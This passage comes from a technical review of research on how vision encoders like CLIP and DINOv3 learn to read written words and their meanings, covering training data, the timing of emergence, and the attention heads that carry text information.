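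Lin and colleagues also trained a CLIP model on 107 million pairs whose images had no detected text. Its average similarity between drawn words and their spellings was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for a model trained on all of LAION-2B. It still classified 52.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so an encoder can become fairly good at recognising objects without learning to read well. *Less is More* (2023) likewise filtered out images with text regions and raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.2% to 70.8%. The filtered model also scored 68.8% on a new set of typographic attacks, while almost all the models it was compared with scored below 50%.

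Lin and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns to read from captions that repeat the text in an image. The evidence is strong for spelling, but word meaning may have other sources too, since Gjølbye and colleagues find some of it in DINOv3, which learns without captions.

### A late rise

Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* that reading appears late and abruptly in training instead of improving steadily with the model's other abilities, even though repeated captions are present from the first batch.

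The researchers built 3,000 triples, each with a caption (such as "Person standing in the library by the books"), an ordinary picture of the scene and a picture of the written caption. They made both pictures with an image generator, varied the fonts, colours, backgrounds and positions of the text, and discarded illegible results. In the main test, the model is given a picture of a written caption and has to pick the most similar of the 3,000 captions. The score, Recall@1, is the share of pictures for which the right caption ranks first. Guessing would score 0.03%.

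Park and colleagues trained three ViT-B/16 models on DataComp-1B, which contains 1.4 billion image–caption pairs from the web, and saved 32 checkpoints from each run. The runs lasted for 256 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion samples, where a sample is one pair that the model processes. In all three, reading appeared at around 200 million samples. That is near the end of the shortest run but less than a sixth of the way through the longest, so the onset seems to depend on how much data the model has processed rather than how much training remains. ImageNet accuracy, by contrast, improved from the start.

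Park and colleagues then tested 114 public OpenCLIP models that varied in architecture and training data. Models with less than about 40% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet could hardly read the captions, and reading scores rose sharply above that level. They suggest that contrastive training favours the content of pictures first and symbols later.

The loss makes it plausible that CLIP learns to recognise objects before it learns to read. Recognising a dog, a car or a book helps match nearly every image to its caption, and coarse features are enough to begin with. Reading helps with a minority of pairs, and the encoder has to recognise several letters before it can tell one word from another. The text encoder also has to give similar-looking words distinct vectors, because otherwise the loss doesn't train the image encoder to tell them apart.

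But the experiments with selected data make it doubtful that an encoder has to reach 40% accuracy on ImageNet before it can read. The models that Lin and colleagues trained on images with text reached only 5 to 13%, yet they matched drawn words better than models with much higher accuracy. Their model trained on images without text passed 50% but was poor at matching drawn words. These results aren't directly comparable with those for whole captions, because single words are easier. Still, the 40% mark seems to come from the usual mixture of web data.

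### From the caption to the scene

By the end of training, the ViT-B/16 models matched more than 70% of the rendered captions to the right text. Park and colleagues also tested whether each rendered caption was closest, among all 3,000 pictures, to the ordinary picture of the same scene. The models learned to do this later and improved slowly, succeeding on about 10% of the captions after more than a billion samples. A larger model, ViT-L/16, reached about 20%.

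The gap matters because a model can pass the first test by matching spelling. The text encoder receives the same words in text form, so the two encoders can produce matching embeddings just by identifying which words are present. The picture of the library contains none of these words, so to place the rendered caption near it, the image encoder has to connect "library" and "books" with what libraries and books look like.

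An encoder could even do well at everything CLIP trains it for and still fail the second test. Suppose embeddings had just two directions, one for what a scene contains and one for spelling:

$$x_{\text{scene}} = (1, 0), \qquad x_{\text{rendered}} = (0, 1), \qquad y_{\text{caption}} = (0.71, 0.71)$$

The caption has a similarity of 0.71 with both images, but the images have a similarity of 0 with each other. The contrastive loss compares images only with captions, so it doesn't directly correct this. Park and colleagues explain the delay in much the same way.

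The 10% is about 300 times the chance rate. A perfect score isn't a realistic comparison, because even a caption supplied as characters doesn't always lead to the right picture. In *CLIPPO*, discussed below, a standard CLIP model of similar size finds the right photograph for a COCO caption 31% of the time. The two tests use different pictures, but the comparison suggests that about 10% is a substantial part of the achievable accuracy.

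A model could pass the second test without understanding the whole sentence, either. It may only need to connect "library" and "books" with the right kinds of picture, as when Materzyńska and colleagues matched photographs to written names. Failure is also ambiguous, because the visual features shared by all rendered text may lead the model to match a caption to a scene that happens to contain a sign. Subtracting averages, as Gjølbye and colleagues did, might raise the score without any further training.

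### Is the jump a product of the score?

The abruptness is harder to interpret. Researchers had already debated sudden jumps in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) replied that the way researchers score the answers can produce such jumps.

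Schaeffer and colleagues argue that tests with no partial credit can make steady improvement look sudden. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability $p$, and the digits are independent, the whole answer is right with probability $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, $p^5$ rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. A model can therefore improve steadily at individual digits while its score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, came from two scores of this kind. They also deliberately produced a jump in networks that classify handwritten digits, by counting a success only when a network got every digit in a group right.

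Recall@1 is just as unforgiving, because a picture earns nothing when its caption comes second out of 3,000. In a simplified model, let the similarities of the 2,999 wrong captions follow a normal distribution, and let the right caption lie $d$ standard deviations above their average. The chance that it beats all of them is

$$P(\text{first}) = \Phi(d)^{2999}$$

where $\Phi(d)$ is the probability that it beats any one of them.

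| Lead of the right caption, $d$ | Wrong captions expected ahead of it | Chance of coming first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 0.03% or less |
| 1 | 476 | 0% |
| 2 | 68 | 0% |
| 3 | 4 | 2% |
| 3.5 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 91% |

If the lead grew steadily through training, Recall@1 would not rise above 2% until the model had made three-quarters of its progress, and most of the visible improvement would come in the last quarter. Real captions differ in difficulty, which would make the rise less steep, but Recall@1 would still miss most of the early progress. It could therefore make reading seem to appear later and more suddenly than it does.

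Park and colleagues report a second score, preference, which is the share of captions that are more similar to the rendered text than to the ordinary picture. It also rises at around 200 million samples. This score compares the rendered text with only one alternative instead of 2,999, so a steady improvement is less likely to show up as a jump. A jump could still appear if the ordinary picture leads by about the same amount on most captions, because the rendered text would then overtake it on all of them at nearly the same time.

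The spacing of the checkpoints is another limit. The longest run has one every 40 million samples, or about 2,400 training steps, so a rise that took all of those steps could look instantaneous on a graph. The shortest run has one every 8 million samples, which shows the rise in more detail.

Other evidence suggests that the score isn't the whole explanation. ImageNet accuracy is also all-or-nothing, since the right category must beat 999 others, yet it improves gradually in the same models. ImageNet categories probably vary more in difficulty than the rendered captions do, so they would cross the threshold at different times. This could explain some of the contrast, but probably not all of it.

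Some jumps in language models' performance still appear when researchers change how they score it. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and plotted their test results against training loss. On MMLU, an exam benchmark, the models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve. The same threshold appeared when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer, which reflects partial progress. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and in models' internal representations.

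Park and colleagues adopt half of Du and colleagues' method. They plot reading against training loss but keep Recall@1 as the score, so the jump could still be an effect of that score. The saved checkpoints are enough to test this, by plotting the right caption's average rank or its average lead over the wrong ones. If the lead grew slowly from the beginning, the jump would be mostly an effect of the score. If it stayed near zero until 200 million samples and then rose sharply, the encoder itself would have changed.

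A genuine jump would have a plausible mechanism. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) trained no image encoders but studied language models with ten different random starting points at each of five sizes. Abilities appeared suddenly, at times that varied from run to run, when a model learned the attention patterns that a task needed. Reading in a vision transformer relies on attention heads too, so it could depend on a similar step. (This would be a change over training, which is different from a sharp change between the layers of a finished network.)

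If so, the timing might depend partly on luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models of the same size that learned addition from different starting points split into two groups, one good at longer sums and one poor at them. The timing of reading seems more regular, since it appeared at roughly 200 million samples in all three of Park and colleagues' runs. Several runs of the same length would be a better test.

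### Training on captions drawn as pictures

In ordinary CLIP training, some images happen to contain text. In *CLIPPO*, Tschannen, Mustafa and Houlsby (2022) made rendered text the training signal. They drew each caption on a blank image, passed it through the same vision transformer that processes the pictures, and applied CLIP's usual loss to the picture and caption embeddings. The model has no text encoder and receives text only as pixels.

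This loss compares rendered captions directly with pictures of what they describe, which CLIP's loss doesn't do. A model trained this way finds the right COCO photograph for a rendered caption 30.1% of the time. A standard CLIP model, trained on the same data but given the captions as characters, scores 31.3%. A vision transformer can therefore connect written captions with scenes nearly as well as a separate text encoder does. The low scores that Park and colleagues found are more likely to come from CLIP's training objective than from a limit on what such an encoder can learn from pixels.

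Tschannen and colleagues also tested language understanding on GLUE, a set of tasks for language models. They drew the sentences as images for CLIPPO and fine-tuned the whole network on each task. Unlike linear-probe scores, these scores measure how well the training prepared the network for fine-tuning. The table includes three of the tasks. SST-2 is the film-review test, STS-B asks how similar two sentences are in meaning, and CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical. On the last two, a score near 0 means the model has learned nothing useful.

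| Model | Training data | SST-2 | STS-B | CoLA | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP image encoder | Pictures and captions | 78.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 55.5 |
| CLIP text encoder | Pictures and captions | 86.2 | 65.0 | 6.6 | 65.9 |
| CLIPPO | Pictures and rendered captions | 86.8 | 80.5 | 1.8 | 68.6 |
| CLIPPO | Half of the above, half rendered sentence pairs | 92.9 | 83.4 | 38.9 | 76.6 |
| CLIPPO | Rendered sentence pairs only | 93.3 | 84.7 | 50.9 | 78.4 |
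| BERT | Text as characters | 92.6 | 88.8 | 60.3 | 83.1 |

CLIPPO does far better than CLIP's image encoder and slightly better than its text encoder. The image encoder scores only 5.2 on STS-B, whereas CLIP models reached about 65 on Visual STS. Unlike Visual STS, this test puts both sentences in one image, so the encoder has to compare them internally, which CLIP's training on captions rarely required.

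The CoLA column shows that CLIPPO learned almost nothing about grammar from captions, even when all of them were rendered as pixels. Tschannen and colleagues point out that web captions are rarely grammatical sentences, and many are strings of keywords. A model can match "dog beach sunset" to its photograph without learning how to combine those words in a sentence.

Scores on CoLA rose only when Tschannen and colleagues added rendered pairs of consecutive sentences from web pages, which the model had to match to each other. But ImageNet accuracy fell from 61.4% to 53.1% when half of the training pairs were sentence pairs. In shorter runs without any pictures, training on consecutive sentences gave a GLUE average of 77.6, while matching sentences to their translations gave only 61.2. Translations should be closer in meaning than neighbouring sentences are, so similar meaning alone doesn't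 make a pair good training for language understanding.

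## Are captions needed for word meaning to appear?

CLIP could learn word meanings from its pictures, its captions or both. If a network trained only on pictures groups written words by meaning, captions can't be necessary. The best-known picture-only networks are Meta's DINO family. During training, a student network receives one crop of a picture and learns to predict a teacher network's output for another crop of the same picture. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights, so training needs no captions or labels. Networks in another family, MAE, learn to fill in hidden parts of a picture.

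Early results suggested that such models learn nothing about word meaning. As Gjølbye and colleagues report, Wang and Ma found that the meaning of words written over an image had no effect on the predictions of DINOv2, the second generation of the family. Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, reached a similar result, that DINOv2 groups pictures by what they show and not by the words on them. Their method compares two models' similarities over the same $n$ images by subtracting one matrix from the other:

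$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{n}\left(K_{\text{CLIP}} - K_{\text{DINOv2}}\right)$$

Each $K$ contains one model's similarity score for every pair of images. An eigenvector of $\Lambda$ with a large positive eigenvalue gives high weights to images that CLIP groups together and DINOv2 doesn't. Because the method picks out the largest disagreements, it could easily miss a weak trace of word meaning in DINOv2.

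### Following "germany" through the test

Gjølbye and colleagues designed a more sensitive test and applied it to fourteen vision models. They drew each word, such as "germany", on the same 96 photographs, which contained no writing, using six fonts in four vertical positions and varying the size and colour. To make the scrambled controls described earlier, they used a Fourier transform to split the lettering into waves and shifted each wave by a random amount. This produced a patch of the same size with a similar mix of coarse and fine detail but no letters.

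Let $a_{s,w}$ be the image encoder's vector for photograph $s$ with word $w$ drawn on it, and $b_{s,w}$ its vector for the same photograph with the scrambled version. The average difference $d_w$ and the word's direction $t_w$ are

$$d_w = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{s=1}^{96}\left(a_{s,w} - b_{s,w}\right), \qquad t_w = d_w - \frac{1}{1561}\sum_{v} d_v$$

The first formula gives the average effect of replacing scrambled lettering with "germany". The second subtracts the average of these effects over the whole vocabulary of 1,481 words and names plus 80 made-up words.

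The second step matters because most of the effect is the same for every word. In the median model, the shared part accounts for 88% of the squared length of the uncentred vectors. As an invented example, suppose the vectors for "germany" and "berlin" are both (10, 1) and the vector for "meatloaf" is (10, −2). The cosine similarity between "germany" and "meatloaf" is then 0.96. Subtracting the average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) for "germany" and (0, −2) for "meatloaf", and the similarity falls to −1. In CLIP-B, the CLIP model in the study, the shared part accounts for only 27%, so more of the response depends on the word.

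With a direction for every word, the last step is to find the nearest neighbours of "germany" among the other 1,560.

| Model | Nearest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-H | berlin (0.87) | vienna (0.62) | edelweiss (0.57) |
| DINOv3-7B | berlin (0.78) | austria (0.58) | vienna (0.57) |
| CLIP-B | berlin (0.62) | austria (0.44) | poland (0.43) |
| Web-DINO-1B | hungary (0.70) | guyana (0.67) | generous (0.65) |
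| DINOv2-G | meatloaf (0.62) | gatorade (0.62) | heineken (0.61) |

The two DINOv3 models, which were trained without captions, produce much the same results as CLIP. DINOv2-G's three neighbours for "germany" all have eight letters, one more than "germany" itself, so the model may be responding to little more than the width of the word.

Web-DINO-1B, another image-only model, shows why the test needs controls for spelling. Its neighbours for "germany" include "hungary", with "guyana" and "generous" ranked behind it, which suggests that the model is matching spelling rather than meaning. To measure such resemblance, Gjølbye and colleagues divide the number of distinct letters that two words share by the number that appear in either. "Germany" and "hungary" share five letters out of nine, or 0.56, while "germany" and "berlin" share three out of ten, or 0.30. For every relation in meaning that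 they test, the average overlap is at most 0.0125 higher than for random pairs of the same lengths, so shared letters can't explain why a model finds many of the capitals.

They used a different control for categories. They sorted 384 nouns by spelling into four clusters, each with 16 animals, 16 foods and so on, so that knowing a word's cluster doesn't help to guess its category. They did the same with 192 brand names from six industries.

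### Two image-only models that pass

The table gives the main results as percentages. The first four columns show how often a word's partner is among its ten nearest neighbours. A one-letter neighbour is a look-alike such as *touch* for *torch*, and the fourth column combines plurals with pairs like *disappear* and *appear*. The last column shows the share of a noun's ten nearest nouns that are in its category. The Qwen3 models are text encoders that receive the words as characters.

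| Model | Capital | Synonym | One-letter neighbour | Plural or base form | Nouns of same category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B (captions) | 55 | 20 | 85 | 99 | 30 |
| SigLIP2-B (captions) | 18 | 6 | 95 | 100 | 32 |
| DINOv3-7B | 60 | 10 | 62 | 85 | 31 |
| DINOv3-H | 60 | 6 | 61 | 81 | 27 |
| DINOv3-L | 12 | 1 | 82 | 73 | 22 |
| DINOv3-B | 0 | 0 | 65 | 33 | 19 |
| Web-DINO-1B | 0 | 1 | 55 | 29 | 19 |
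| DINOv2, three sizes | 0–2 | 0–1 | 35–44 | 7–9 | 17–18 |
| MAE, three sizes | 0–2 | 0–1 | 51–55 | 4–9 | 18–19 |
| Untrained ViT-B | 2 | 1 | 33 | 5 | 18 |
| Qwen3, three sizes | 60–98 | 69–74 | 21–26 | 87–89 | 71 |
| Chance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 16 |

DINOv3-H and DINOv3-7B find the capital for 60% of the countries, as often as the smallest text encoder does. With only 60 pairs, the standard error is about six points, so their lead over CLIP is weak evidence of a real difference. The lead also depends on the direction of the search, since starting from the capital and looking for the country lowers the scores of both DINOv3 models and raises CLIP's. The three models are also close on brands, where 33 to 35% of a brand's nearest neighbours come from its own industry, compared with 18% in the untrained network.

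The evidence for synonyms is weaker. The 6% for DINOv3-H is nine words out of 150 and the 10% for DINOv3-7B is fifteen, where chance would give about one. A finer measure is how many standard deviations a synonym pair's similarity lies above the average for all word pairs. This is 0.9 for both large DINOv3 models, 1.75 for CLIP-B and 0.33 for the untrained network, so synonyms are more similar than average in the DINOv3 models, but only slightly. Words that look alike are much more similar, at about 3 standard deviations above average in the DINOv3 models and 5.5 in CLIP-B.

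The large DINOv3 models also don't seem to distinguish synonyms from antonyms. A model that represents sameness of meaning should place *brave* closer to *bold* than to *cowardly*. On 50 triplets of this kind, DINOv3-H chose the synonym 27 times and DINOv3-7B 23 times, no better than chance. CLIP-B chose it 33 times, which is not significant after correcting for the number of models tested, while the text encoders each chose it at least 48 times. The image encoders therefore seem to have learned something more like a word's topic than its definition.

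The fourth column helps explain the failures of the older models. Adding an "s" to a centred word shifts all the other letters, so "road" and "roads" share fewer pixels than "torch" and "touch" do. DINOv2 and MAE rarely connect pairs like "road" and "roads". They apparently haven't learned to recognise written words well enough to represent their meaning. We would expect any network that can't read to score zero for capitals, as these two do, whether or not it was trained with captions.

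But reading well isn't enough for word meaning to appear. DINOv3-L finds more look-alikes than the two larger models and nearly as many plurals, yet only 12% of the capitals. Size doesn't determine the result either. Web-DINO-1B finds no capitals, though it has 40 layers and vectors of 1,536 numbers, compared with 32 layers and vectors of 1,280 for DINOv3-H.

Gjølbye and colleagues also found that the step from a country to its capital points in a consistent direction in DINOv3-H and DINOv3-7B, as in word embeddings trained on text. But adding the typical step to a country's vector, as in the king and queen analogy, found the capital no more often than looking at the vectors nearest to the country's, because pairs such as "germany" and "Berlin" are already very close.

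### Written names and pictured things

A network could relate words to each other without connecting any of them to the world. To test for such a connection, Gjølbye and colleagues used the method described earlier for CLIP. They compared the directions of 200 written names, such as "tiger", with the average embeddings of photographs from 1,000 ImageNet categories, and checked whether the right category was among the ten most similar.

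| Model | Right category in top ten | Median rank of right category | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B | 85.5% | 1 | 0.237 |
| DINOv3-H | 64.5% | 1 | 0.234 |
| SigLIP2-B | 63.0% | 2 | 0.184 |
| DINOv3-7B | 32.5% | 154 | 0.120 |
| DINOv3-L | 12.0% | 335 | 0.025 |
| Other image-only models | 0–2% | 461.5 or worse | about 0 |
| Chance | 1% | about 500 | 0 |

Captions could explain why CLIP represents the written word "tiger" and a photographed tiger similarly, since both can occur with captions that mention tigers. But DINOv3-H, which was trained without captions, does almost as well as CLIP on average similarity and better than SigLIP2-B on retrieval.

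Some photographs of an object might also show its name, so a model could match lettering with lettering. When Gjølbye and colleagues used only photographs in which a text detector found nothing, DINOv3-H's average similarity fell only from 0.234 to 0.230. This rules out lettering in the test photographs as the explanation, but the training pictures could still have shown names beside objects.

DINOv3-H beats DINOv3-7B here by a puzzlingly wide margin. Meta trained DINOv3-H and the two smaller DINOv3 models to imitate DINOv3-7B, so DINOv3-H has a clearer version of something it presumably learned from the larger model. Gjølbye and colleagues say they can't explain this. The two successful models are also not independent evidence, because both derive from a single large training run on images.

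### Adding captions to pictures without text

Gjølbye and colleagues next fine-tuned ten of the image-only models to match COCO photographs to the vectors that a frozen Qwen3 text encoder produced for their captions, using the same kind of contrastive loss as CLIP. They removed every photograph with detected text, so none of the models could learn to read by matching a printed word to the same word in a caption. About 461,000 captions remained.

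With four drawings per word instead of 96, DINOv3-H found about 2% of the synonyms before fine-tuning and 11% afterwards, more than the original model found with all 96 drawings. Its grouping of nouns by category also improved. The other nine models barely changed, and the study didn't fine-tune DINOv3-7B.

DINOv2 received the same contrastive training on the same captions and photographs as DINOv3-H but gained almost nothing, which is strong evidence that captions alone don't teach an encoder what written words mean. DINOv2 had no useful representation of written words for the captions to build on. The half a million captions used for fine-tuning are a small fraction of CLIP's training data, but more captioned photographs of this kind would still give a network no examples of writing.

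It is less clear how fine-tuning changed DINOv3-H. Gjølbye and colleagues suggest that the model already represented the relations between words and that fine-tuning made them easier to recover, perhaps by making the embeddings depend less on the font and background. Fine-tuning could equally have taught the model some new relations. A second run with spoken captions is slight evidence for the first explanation. It raised synonym retrieval to 8%, although the speech encoder that supplied the targets doesn't place synonyms together when given single spoken words. The model therefore probably didn't improve by copying that encoder's arrangement of words, but it could have learned new relations from which pictures have similar spoken captions.

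After fine-tuning on written captions, DINOv3-H found more synonyms but not more capitals. Its capital score fell, but by less than it usually varies from one set of four drawings to another.

### What could replace the captions?

A picture can contain a good deal of language without a caption. DINOv3's training pictures come mainly from public Instagram posts and often have writing on them. A model trained only on images therefore has at least two ways to learn something about word meaning.

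One way a network could learn word meaning without captions is from pictures that show objects beside their names. Suppose a zoo poster has a tiger at the top and the word "tiger" at the bottom. If the student network receives a crop of the word while the teacher receives a crop of the animal, the student has to predict the teacher's output for the tiger from the letters alone. Over many such pictures, this would bring the student's output for the written name closer to its output for the object. It could also bring the outputs for "petrol" and "gasoline" closer together, even if the two words never appeared in the same picture, since both appear on fuel pumps.

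The other way is through words that appear together. A travel poster might read "Berlin, Germany", with one word in the student's crop and the other in the teacher's. The student then learns to predict one word from the other, almost regardless of what the picture shows. This resembles how word embeddings are learned from text, where words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors.

The DINOv3 models did better on concrete words than on abstract ones. In searches from either member of a synonym pair, DINOv3-H succeeded for 14 of 75 concrete words and 3 of 75 abstract ones, and DINOv3-7B for 17 and 5. CLIP-B succeeded for 15 concrete words and 17 abstract ones, and the text encoders did better on abstract words. We would expect this pattern if the DINOv3 models learned mainly from objects beside their names, because a photograph can show a flashlight next to the word "flashlight",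 but nothing in a photograph corresponds to an abstract word in that way. Abstract words may also be rarer on signs and packaging, which could explain the difference.

The success with capitals, however, suggests that the models learn from words printed together. A country is hard to photograph, but it is easy to find its name printed next to that of its capital. There is little reason to print both "petrol" and "gasoline" on a sign, which could be why the models find so many more capitals than synonyms. This evidence is still ambiguous, since "berlin" and "germany" may both appear with the same flags and buildings. "Edelweiss", DINOv3-H's third neighbour for "germany", could have come from photographs of the Alps or from the text on souvenirs.

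Gjølbye and colleagues leave the question open because they tested models that were already trained, and either source could produce the same neighbours. One could separate the two sources by training a model on pictures containing invented words, some always beside a particular object and others only beside each other, and then checking which words acquire related neighbours.

### The same pictures with and without captions

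DINOv3 and CLIP differ in size, training pictures and training method, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the captions contribute. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed most of these differences by training one encoder with CLIP's method and another with DINO's, using the same architecture (ViT-B/16), the same 10 million pictures and the same 20 passes through them. The two encoders classify ImageNet photographs about equally well with a linear probe, at 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO.

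They then attached each encoder to a language model and trained the combination to answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. On two sets of questions that require reading, the CLIP version scored 47.5% and the DINO version scored 40.0%. On other kinds of question, the two were almost level. With a different language model, the reading gap shrank to 3.8 points, so part of the gap depends on how well the language model uses what the encoder provides. Strangely, the two encoders tied on questions about documents and charts, which are full of text. Perhaps the print was too small for either of them.

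Liu and colleagues ran a simpler test that needs no language model. They made pictures of single letters and digits and measured how similar each encoder's representations of them were. The average similarity was 0.713 for CLIP and 0.877 for DINO, so CLIP keeps different characters further apart. On simple patterns such as grids and dots, the two encoders scored almost the same (0.497 for CLIP and 0.478 for DINO), which makes it less likely that DINO's similarities are just higher for pictures in general.

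These results are good evidence that captions improve reading when the pictures stay the same. They aren't evidence about word meaning, since telling A from B or copying a title from a book cover requires only spelling. We also wouldn't expect to find word meaning in an image-only ViT-B/16 trained on 10 million pictures, since even DINOv3-B shows none.

The advantage of captions for reading is less certain at a larger scale. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained two-billion-parameter encoders on two billion web pictures, with captions for CLIP and without them for Web-DINO, which uses DINOv2's method. They also selected two subsets of the pictures, one with any kind of text and one with charts, tables or documents, and trained Web-DINO on each for the same number of steps. The table gives scores on four sets of questions about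 text and charts, again with a language model attached.

| Encoder | Pictures used | ChartQA | OCRBench | TextVQA | DocVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All | 32.8 | 32.9 | 52.6 | 26.0 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO | All | 23.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 19.0 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO | Those with text (50.3%) | 31.4 | 27.3 | 51.3 | 23.0 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO | Charts and documents (1.3%) | 47.5 | 29.4 | 52.8 | 32.0 | 40.4 |

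When both models are trained on the full set of pictures, CLIP, which learns from captions, scores about nine points higher on average than Web-DINO, which doesn't. Training Web-DINO on pictures selected for having more text closes most of that gap, and training it on selected charts and documents puts it ahead. But on OCRBench, which tests text recognition, CLIP still scores higher than every version of Web-DINO. The comparison is also uneven, because only Web-DINO was trained on the selected sets.

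Fan and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data, rather than scale or captions alone, is crucial for this kind of task. Their encoder learned only from pixels, although language entered the experiment indirectly because they used a vision-language model to select the pictures with text.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested Web-DINO-1B, a smaller model trained on the full set of pictures. It found no capitals even though about half of those pictures contain text, so text in the training pictures is not enough to produce word meaning. The model may just have had too little capacity or training, since Fan and colleagues found that scores on text and charts kept rising up to seven billion parameters and eight billion pictures. No one has yet reported the word tests for those larger models or for the ones trained on selected pictures, which would be the obvious places to look for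 a second example of what DINOv3 does.

### What is left for the captions to explain

DINOv3 shows that a vision model can learn what single written words mean without contrastive training with text. This conclusion would fail only if DINOv3's training used language in some undisclosed way, and nothing that Gjølbye and colleagues report suggests it did.

The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that captions let an encoder learn word meaning at a much smaller scale. CLIP-B finds the capital for 55% of the countries, while DINOv3-B, DINOv2-B and MAE-B find none, although all four have 12 layers and 768-number vectors. Differences in their training pictures could explain part of this gap. The cleanest way to find out would be to run the capital and synonym tests on pairs of encoders like those of Liu and colleagues, at a scale where the image-only encoder has a chance of passing.

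Captions may also broaden what an encoder learns. Besides succeeding with abstract words, CLIP-B was the only model that clearly combined two written words. Gjølbye and colleagues put clues such as "input" and "sound" on the same picture and tested whether the model represented the pair as close to "microphone". "Sound" alone could also mean a speaker, and "input" alone could mean a camera. In CLIP-B, adding either clue to the other brought the representation closer to the target relative to its rivals, while the DINOv3 models showed no sign of using the broader clue. Even in CLIP-B, the pair did no better than the sum of its two words, which is far from understanding a phrase. The result is also based on only twelve groups of words.

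Of the factors in the original claim, the contrastive loss probably matters least. When Liu and colleagues replaced CLIP's loss with SigLIP's, the average score over all their questions fell only from 41.4% to 40.8%, and using a text encoder already trained on English didn't help either. SigLIP2-B finds far fewer capitals than the large DINOv3 models despite being trained with captions, and the fine-tuned DINOv2 models learned almost nothing about written words despite being trained with both captions and a contrastive loss. CLIP more likely learned word meaning from captions paired with pictures that contain writing, especially where the caption and the writing share words.

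## Where in the network is text read?

In a vision transformer, only the attention heads move information between tokens. So when a written word changes CLIP's answer, some heads must have carried information about the word to the class token. Researchers have found many of these heads, and switching them off makes typographic attacks much less effective.

### Splitting the embedding into heads

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, developed a way to measure what each head adds to the image embedding. A layer of a vision transformer adds its output to the tokens it receives instead of replacing them. The final class token is therefore the sum of its starting value and everything the layers have added to it. Because the projection $P$ is linear, the embedding is a sum too:

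$$M(I) = P z_0^0 + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} c^{l,h} + \sum_{l} P\,m^l, \qquad c^{l,h} = \sum_{i} P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W^{l,h} z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $z_0^0$ is the class token's starting value, $m^l$ is what the small network in layer $l$ adds to it, and $c^{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$. That contribution depends on the vector $z_i^{l-1}$ of each token entering the layer, the attention $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ that the class token pays to it, and a matrix $W^{l,h}$ that the head learned in training. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step.)

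Each contribution has as many numbers as a caption embedding, so we can take the dot product of the two. Suppose a photograph of a dog with "pizza" written on it has a dot product of 3.0 with the caption "a photo of a pizza", before CLIP rescales the image embedding to length 1. If one head's contribution has a dot product of 1.2 with that caption, the head directly accounts for 40% of the total.

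Gandelsman and colleagues tested which parts of the network matter by replacing a part's contribution with its average over many photographs, so that it no longer varied from picture to picture. Doing this to the small networks in all the layers at once lowered ViT-L/14's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet only from 75.3% to 74.1%, and doing it to all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference. Almost everything that directly shapes the embedding therefore comes from the attention heads in the last four layers.

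Their algorithm TextSpan describes these heads in words. It starts with 3,498 sentences that ChatGPT wrote about pictures, such as "An image with dogs", and embeds them with CLIP's text encoder. For each head, it collects the head's contributions to the embeddings of many pictures and finds the sentence whose direction explains the most variation in them. It then removes that direction from the contributions and from the remaining sentence embeddings, and repeats the search. When each head's output is limited to the directions of 60 sentences, CLIP reaches 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet.

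Many of the lists mix subjects, but some cover only one. The top five sentences for head 8 in layer 22 of ViT-L/14 describe photos with the letters V, F, D, T and X, and Gandelsman and colleagues label this head "Letters". The list for a "Counting" head includes both "Image with four people" and "An image of the number 3", so this head may respond to written numerals as well as to groups of objects.

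We can't tell from the label "Letters" whether the head can distinguish whole words, because TextSpan can only choose from the sentences it is given. The decomposition also leaves out indirect effects. If a head in the middle of the network passes information about letters to the class token and a later head uses it, the effect is attributed only to the later head.

Still, the head labels are good enough to use for changing a model's behaviour. Waterbirds is a collection of pictures in which a bird's usual background can mislead a classifier. When Gandelsman and colleagues averaged out the heads that responded to locations, ViT-L/14's accuracy on the hardest group of pictures rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing heads that respond to text could similarly make CLIP less sensitive to misleading written labels.

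### When the word reaches the class token

In *Dyslexify*, Lorenz Hufe and colleagues looked for the layer at which information about a written word reaches the class token. They wrote the name of a wrong category at a random position on each photograph from ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. At every layer they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to predict the object and one to predict the written name. They tested five OpenCLIP models, ranging in size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG.

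The probe for the written name does poorly in the early layers, then improves sharply in the second half of the network. At the last layer, it is over 99% accurate in every model. The probe for the object improves gradually throughout the network.

The sharp rise shows when the name reaches the class token, but the encoder may have recognised the word earlier, in the patch tokens that cover the lettering, which these probes don't examine. The probe also has only 100 names to choose from, so rough information about which letters are present would be enough to tell most of them apart.

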